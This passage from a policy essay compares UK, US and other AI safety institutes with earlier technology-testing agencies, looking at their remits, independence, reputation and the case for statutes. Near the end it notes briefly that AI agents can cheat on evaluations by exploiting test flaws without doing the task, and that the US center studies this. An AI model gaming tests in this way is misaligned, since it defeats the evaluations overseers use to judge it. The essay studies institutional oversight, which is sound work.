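The Peace Corps is hard to classify in a study of survival. A researcher who classified it by origin would count it as a long-lived agency created by the executive, although it has had a statute for almost its entire existence. Classifying agencies by their later status would bias the comparison in another way, because an agency has to survive long enough for Congress to give it a statute. Agencies that failed before then would all be counted as having no statute, which would make that group look shorter-lived. The Peace Corps also spent the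 1970s inside a larger volunteer agency called ACTION before becoming independent again, so a researcher who treated every merger as an ending would count it as two agencies.

Kennedy also created the US Agency for International Development (USAID) by executive order in November 1961. Congress had passed a law on foreign aid two months earlier but had let him decide how to organize the work. The agency survived repeated attempts to close it, including one in 2001 that Lewis mentions. By then it had a firmer legal basis, because a 1998 law had recognized it as a separate agency while folding two other foreign affairs agencies into the State Department.

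In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled USAID despite its statute. It froze most foreign aid within days of taking office, then canceled most of the agency's programs and removed nearly all of its staff. On July 1 the State Department took over what was left. Congress had not voted to abolish the agency, so it still existed in law, but the statute had not protected its work.

A researcher could still count USAID as alive after July 2025 based on the law, but not based on its staff and programs. Carpenter and Lewis excluded agencies that politicians had left in place but made ineffective, partly because they considered them rare. If such cases become more common, figures from 1946 to 1997 will overstate how much a statute protects an agency.

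## What the cases share and where they differ

The table sets three of the AI bodies beside the four earlier ones.

| Body | Founding instrument | Host | Who chooses the head | Money | Power over companies | Control of publication | When the government or its priorities changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Ministers' decision, 2023 | Science and technology department | Ministers | Department's budget | None | Department, which has let it publish | Renamed; bias dropped; funding kept |
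| US center | Commerce Department decision, 2023 | NIST | Commerce Secretary | Appropriation, plus a loan | None | Department and White House, which halted most model reports | Renamed twice; tasks revised; testing kept |
| EU AI Office | Commission decision, 2024 | Commission's digital department | Commission | EU spending program | Commission can demand documents and impose fines | Commission | AI Act added enforcement |
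| Committee on Safety of Drugs | Ministers' decision, 1963 | Health ministry | Health minister | Health ministry | Companies' promise to obey | Minister, who kept names secret | New minister kept its methods and put them into law |
| National Bureau of Standards | Statute, 1901 | Commerce Department | President, with Senate consent | Appropriation and military work | None, though other agencies acted on its results | Department, which stopped its circulars in 1953 | Director dismissed, then reinstated |
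| Office of Technology Assessment | Statute, 1972 | Congress | Board of members of Congress | Its own line in a yearly bill | None | Board | New majority ended its funding |
| Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee | Department's charter, 1974 | NIH | Health department | NIH's budget | Loss of NIH grants | Met in public | Lost its approval role, then its name |

None of the seven bodies controlled its own money, and politicians or senior officials could replace the head of any of them. They differ more in how many people had to agree before a body could be closed or its work stopped. Closing the Office of Technology Assessment took votes in both houses of Congress, whereas a few officials could stop the American center's reports with an instruction.

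### Remit

Testing remained the main job of both the British and American bodies through every change of name. When HM Treasury announced the extra £120 million for the British institute in October 2026, it said the money would go to testing new AI systems and developing technical standards. Testing has, if anything, become more central to the American body's work. The Commerce Department put standards first in 2023, but four of the six tasks on NIST's current list for the center involve evaluations.

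The two bodies also produce similar work, although one has "security" in its name and the other has "innovation". Both evaluated the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in 2026. The American center put its overall abilities about six months behind OpenAI's. The AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, on cyber tasks and found them level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 that gap had been six to ten months. The two bodies measured different things, so their findings agree only roughly.

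The public remits of both bodies stopped including bias and discrimination within four months of each other in 2025, under a Labour government in Britain and a Republican one in the United States, so party politics does not fully explain the change. One possible explanation is that intelligence agencies, the police and other parts of government use tests for weapons and cyberattacks and would complain if the work stopped, whereas bias research mostly served people outside government. Another is that universities can study bias in released models without secret knowledge, and the UK government had said in 2023 that the institute would concentrate on research that others could not or did not do. This second explanation fits less well with the survival of the British work on persuasion, which outsiders can also do. The first fits better, because persuasion research is also useful to the parts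 of government concerned with foreign disinformation.

The two lists differ on loss of control. In an October 2025 answer in the House of Lords, Baroness Lloyd of Effra still included "risks from autonomous systems" among the British institute's subjects. The American list gives only cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. But the center's web page features a research post on how AI agents cheat on evaluations, which is closely related to the problem of controlling them, so the official list does not fully show what the staff study.

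In Britain, the "security" name mostly reflected a choice the institute had already made. Araujo and colleagues listed what the institute's published evaluations had covered by May 2024: help with cyberattacks, expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, the ability to act autonomously, and resistance to attempts to get around safeguards. The list did not include bias, which Kyle removed from the remit nine months later, so Kyle and Hogarth were probably right about where the testers had spent their time. The criminal misuse team was new, but Kyle announced it together with the name, so neither can have caused the other.

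The American center received its 2025 name and a new list of tasks on the same day, so it is impossible to tell whether the name caused the change in its work or only recorded it. The 2026 name had little to do with the center. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, noted that some experts find the term "super intelligence" more aspirational than accurate. A name could still change a body slowly, by affecting who applies to work there and which agencies propose joint projects, but less than two years after the first renamings, it is too early to see such effects.

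### Autonomy

The British and American bodies began with similar legal forms, and neither had its own statute. The British body still publishes its findings about American models while the American body mostly does not, so legal form can't explain the difference.

Differences in staff and funding partly explain why the British testers have more findings than the Americans. In October 2024 Araujo and colleagues put the American institute at about a dozen staff and $10 million, and the British one at dozens of researchers and around £100 million, so the gap opened under Biden. The small budget does not explain why the American center stopped publishing model reports, because it had been publishing them on that budget until officials told it to stop.

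The host department is a more promising explanation. On August 19, 2026, the Commerce Department revised its scientific integrity policy, which also covers its agencies. According to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the department removed its commitments to protect data from suppression, delay or alteration, and left out independent review of scientific methods. Wyden (2026), a Democratic senator who also wrote to Lutnick, said the change could affect the work of NIST, among other bodies. Both letters are mainly about the Census Bureau, which had published a disputed report on noncitizen voting the day before the revision.

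The revision came two months after the halt, so it can't have caused the halt. The older, stricter policy was in force in June and did not prevent it. The episode shows a weakness in Ted Lieu's bill, which would require the center to follow NIST's scientific-integrity rules. If the executive branch can rewrite those rules without Congress, a bill would have to spell out the protections itself. The center's host can't be the whole explanation, since Cairncross, one of the officials who reportedly ordered the halt, works in the White House.

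The American political system does not appear to protect the center better than the British system protects the institute, even though Congress is separate from the president and can investigate his departments, while a British government normally controls the House of Commons. A Commons committee with a government majority took evidence from the institute in October 2026 and then criticized the government's inaction. In the same month Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). She gave Lutnick until November 6 to answer. Her complaint was about the department in general, and as a member of the minority she could not force a reply. Separation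 of powers protects an agency only when the majority in Congress is willing to use it, and Republican support for the center has so far produced letters and a committee vote.

The two governments also have different stakes in the companies. When the White House asked to see new models before the British did, the explanation given was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A government that sees the leading models as national assets and possible weapons has more reason to control what its own testers publish about them. British ministers have less to lose when their institute finds a flaw in an American product. This difference in stakes probably explains more than the choice of host does, though that is hard to test with only two countries.

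The British institute's leaders have had closer ties to government. People who set it up or ran it have advised prime ministers, and according to Transformer, regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre also use its findings. In the United States, one director lost the job partly because of where he had worked before. But ties to government bring influence more reliably than they bring independence. The American officials who now report informally to the White House, for example, have not regained the right to publish.

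The British institute may also be no more autonomous than the center and may simply have been luckier in its ministers. No minister is known to have tried to suppress one of its findings, but the one time a minister openly wanted a subject dropped, it was dropped. The 17-day interruption of 2026 tested the institute's access to models, which depends on the US government and the companies, so outsiders learned little from it about the institute's independence from the British government.

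### Reputation

The British institute has won support from several groups. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help, and that specialists have joined the institute for less than companies would pay them. Two successive governments have kept up its funding. It is much less clear whether the general public trusts the institute or has heard of it.

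In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic credited the institute with finding flaws. This is fairly good evidence of its technical skill, because a company's engineers can check whether a reported flaw is real. It is weaker evidence of overall performance, because the companies decide what to publish and benefit from showing that they cooperated with a government. A list of flaws found also doesn't show how many the testers missed. A better measure would compare the institute's findings before a release with the problems users discovered afterward, but this would require both the institute and the company to publish more than they do.

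The American center's reputation rests more on its staff, whom Transformer called some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. It also has supporters in both parties and at OpenAI. But Araujo and colleagues found in 2024 that only the British institute had published significant work on concrete evaluations. The American center was already behind in visible results before the halt, which widened the gap.

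Neither body can easily dispel doubts about its impartiality. Araujo and colleagues recorded the criticism that such institutes had productively close ties to industry but might lose their objectivity. The British government has since given critics more grounds for concern by planning an AI Biosecurity Lab that will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose products the government also examines. That maximum is about three times what the institute spends in a year. The lab is separate from the institute, and there is no sign that the credits have affected any test.

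The halt on reports is particularly harmful to the center because it was selective. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an AP story carried by ABC News, draws a comparison with car safety, where federal researchers crash cars into walls and share the results with the public. If they shared only the results for imported cars, buyers would learn something about imports, but they could not tell whether domestic cars were any safer, or whether a missing result meant that a car had done well, done badly or never been tested. The center is now in roughly this position. Its finding that GLM-5.2 would help with cyberattacks would be more useful alongside results from the same test on American models.

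A testing body can keep secrets and still be respected. Dunlop's committee did not publish the names of rejected drugs, but it was widely respected because its main audiences were companies, which knew its decisions, and doctors, who could see which drugs reached the market. The American center makes no comparable decision that outsiders can see. By contrast, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met in public, and those meetings won it defenders who helped prevent its abolition in 1996.

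The center's existing credibility may also fade sooner than the Bureau of Standards' did. In 1953 Astin had fifty years of the bureau's measurements behind him, and a good measurement of a physical constant stays useful for decades. An evaluation of an AI model loses much of its interest when the developer replaces the model a few months later. The AP also reported departures from the center, and scientists who want other scientists to see their work have a reason to leave.

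### Have the institutes been imprinted?

The table applies Marquis and Tilcsik's three conditions for imprinting to the most plausible feature of each of five AI bodies.

| Body | Possible imprint | Sensitive period | Reflects its surroundings then? | Has it persisted through change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Concern about losing control of AI | April to November 2023 | Yes: Bletchley and Hogarth's own worries | Yes, but later ministers shared the concern |
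| US center | Voluntary agreements with developers | November 2023 to August 2024, perhaps again in June 2025 | Partly: NIST had long worked this way | Yes, but the Trump administration wanted them |
| EU AI Office | Testing and enforcement in one office | January to August 2024 | Yes: lawmakers were finishing the AI Act | The act now requires enforcement |
| South Korean institute | Safety work combined with help for Korean companies | November 2024 to January 2025 | Yes: the Assembly was passing a law to promote AI | Yes, but the new governing party had voted for that law |
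| Japanese institute | No research and development of its own | December 2023 to February 2024 | Probably | Unclear: later governments had little reason to object |

All five cases meet the first two conditions at least in part. None clearly passes the stricter test for the third, which requires the feature to survive when the government would prefer something else and no law or other constraint keeps it in place.

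A better British candidate may be the institute's reliance on companies' consent. It reflects Sunak's decision in 2023 to move quickly without legislation, and it has continued even though the Labour government promised to end it. But Labour could have introduced its bill and did not. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether the institute would gain binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. The consent model survived because ministers no longer wanted to replace it, or at least had higher priorities.

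Some early features have disappeared, which counts against any strong version of the idea that such features last. The British institute lost its bias research within 16 months of its founding. The American center's current tasks include resisting foreign rules but not aligning its work with allied institutes, which the department had promised in 2023.

Three years is too short to settle the matter, partly because many of the founders are still there. In mid-2026, Hogarth was still the British chair and Paul Christiano was still the American head of AI safety. If an institute behaves as it did in 2023, the reason may be that the same people run it. Imprinting would be more convincing if successors who hadn't lived through the events that produced the founders' habits kept them anyway. If June 2025 was a second founding for the American center, the third condition can't be properly tested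 until the government responsible, which is still in office, leaves or changes its mind. Canada, France and India launched their institutes only between November 2024 and January 2025, and Australia announced its own in November 2025. Singapore's grew out of a center founded earlier.

The drug committee's history suggests that the lasting influence of an agency's founders may take many years to show. The most likely such influence there was the founders' preoccupation with new drugs. Nobody could have identified it in 1967, and it became visible only when officials took until 1990 to finish reviewing the older drugs.

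### Legislating early or waiting

Supporters of an early statute expect three things from it, and the evidence for them is uneven. One is protection, which is why Transformer argues for writing the American center into law. Agencies with a statute tend to last longer, but a statute protects an agency's existence better than its work.

An engineer deciding whether to leave a company for a government body, or a company deciding whether to build a testing schedule around one, also cares whether that body will exist in five years. Ministers can promise that it will, as British ministers did in their 2023 funding pledge, but Congress or Parliament can make that promise harder to break.

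The most straightforward argument for a law is that it grants powers. A government needs one to guarantee access to models, whatever it thinks about protection, as the Commons business committee and Cavanaugh and Camilleri both pointed out in November.

The British founding paper makes the case for waiting. Ministers wrote that governments could regulate effectively only if they first understood the technology better, and that the institute's work would inform the rules. They also wanted the institute to adjust its activities as the field changed and expected its list of testing priorities to grow. Araujo and colleagues' case for small institutes without regulatory powers also supports waiting. The best historical support is Kenneth Robinson's view that four years of voluntary drug review had improved his bill.

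A law passed at the end of 2023 would probably have become outdated in places. A British act might have listed bias and left out ordinary crime. An American one would have protected Raimondo's institute, including parts that Lutnick removed 18 months later. Some people would say such a law fixed the wrong mandate, while others would say that statutes are meant to make mandates hard to change. They disagree partly about technology and partly about whether a newly elected government should be able to change an agency's purpose on its own.

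Waiting also depends on legislators being able to choose when to act. Charlie Bullock described the politics of AI to Transformer as "punctuated equilibria", long quiet periods broken by short bursts of lawmaking, and expected the next burst to follow some frightening event. Legislators who wait may therefore still have to write the law in a hurry. Britain avoided this after thalidomide because the voluntary scheme let ministers respond at once and gave them five years to draft the act. The AI institutes could serve the same purpose, but only if someone drafts legislation in the meantime.

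A statute can fix some things and leave others open. Duties to publish findings and rights of access to models would probably stay useful even if the main dangers changed, whereas a detailed list of risks might not. Legislators could let officials revise the list, or give the law an expiry date, as both of Obernolte's texts do. However, ministers or secretaries would then decide every matter left open, even though the statute was supposed to restrain them.

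### How much the earlier agencies can teach

Hindsight affected the choice of precedents. The Bureau of Standards is remembered for 1953, when its director lost his job and got it back, and the Office of Technology Assessment is remembered because Congress closed it. Historians write less about testing bodies that worked quietly for ten years and then merged into something else. A comparison of well-known cases therefore overrepresents crises and may make politics look more dangerous to such bodies than it usually is.

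Choosing other cases would also suggest other lessons. The AP chose car crash tests, an example that supports publishing results and setting compulsory standards. Someone who starts from Dunlop's committee is more likely to favor voluntary cooperation for a period, and someone who starts from the battery dispute will think about scientific allies. Each comparison is reasonable, but four earlier bodies from two countries are too few to show which is typical. Much of the evidence also comes from interested parties. NIST wrote the history of its own dispute, and the committee's medical assessor described its methods.

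The products differ too. An AI agent may score well on an evaluation by exploiting a flaw in the test without doing the task, which is why the American center has had to study cheating. A battery additive stays the same from one test to the next, and a rat in a toxicity trial cannot cheat. The AI testers' methods are therefore less settled than those of the chemists whom Weeks accused of bias, and honest disagreement about results is more likely. An outside review like the one that vindicated the Bureau might find the AI testers' work competent but be unable to determine whether their results were right.

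Historians could reduce the problem of hindsight by listing every body that a government created to test or review a new technology in a given period, including the forgotten ones, before looking at what became of them. David Lewis's count of American agencies comes closest to such a list, but it leaves out the kinds of body that most resemble an AI safety institute.
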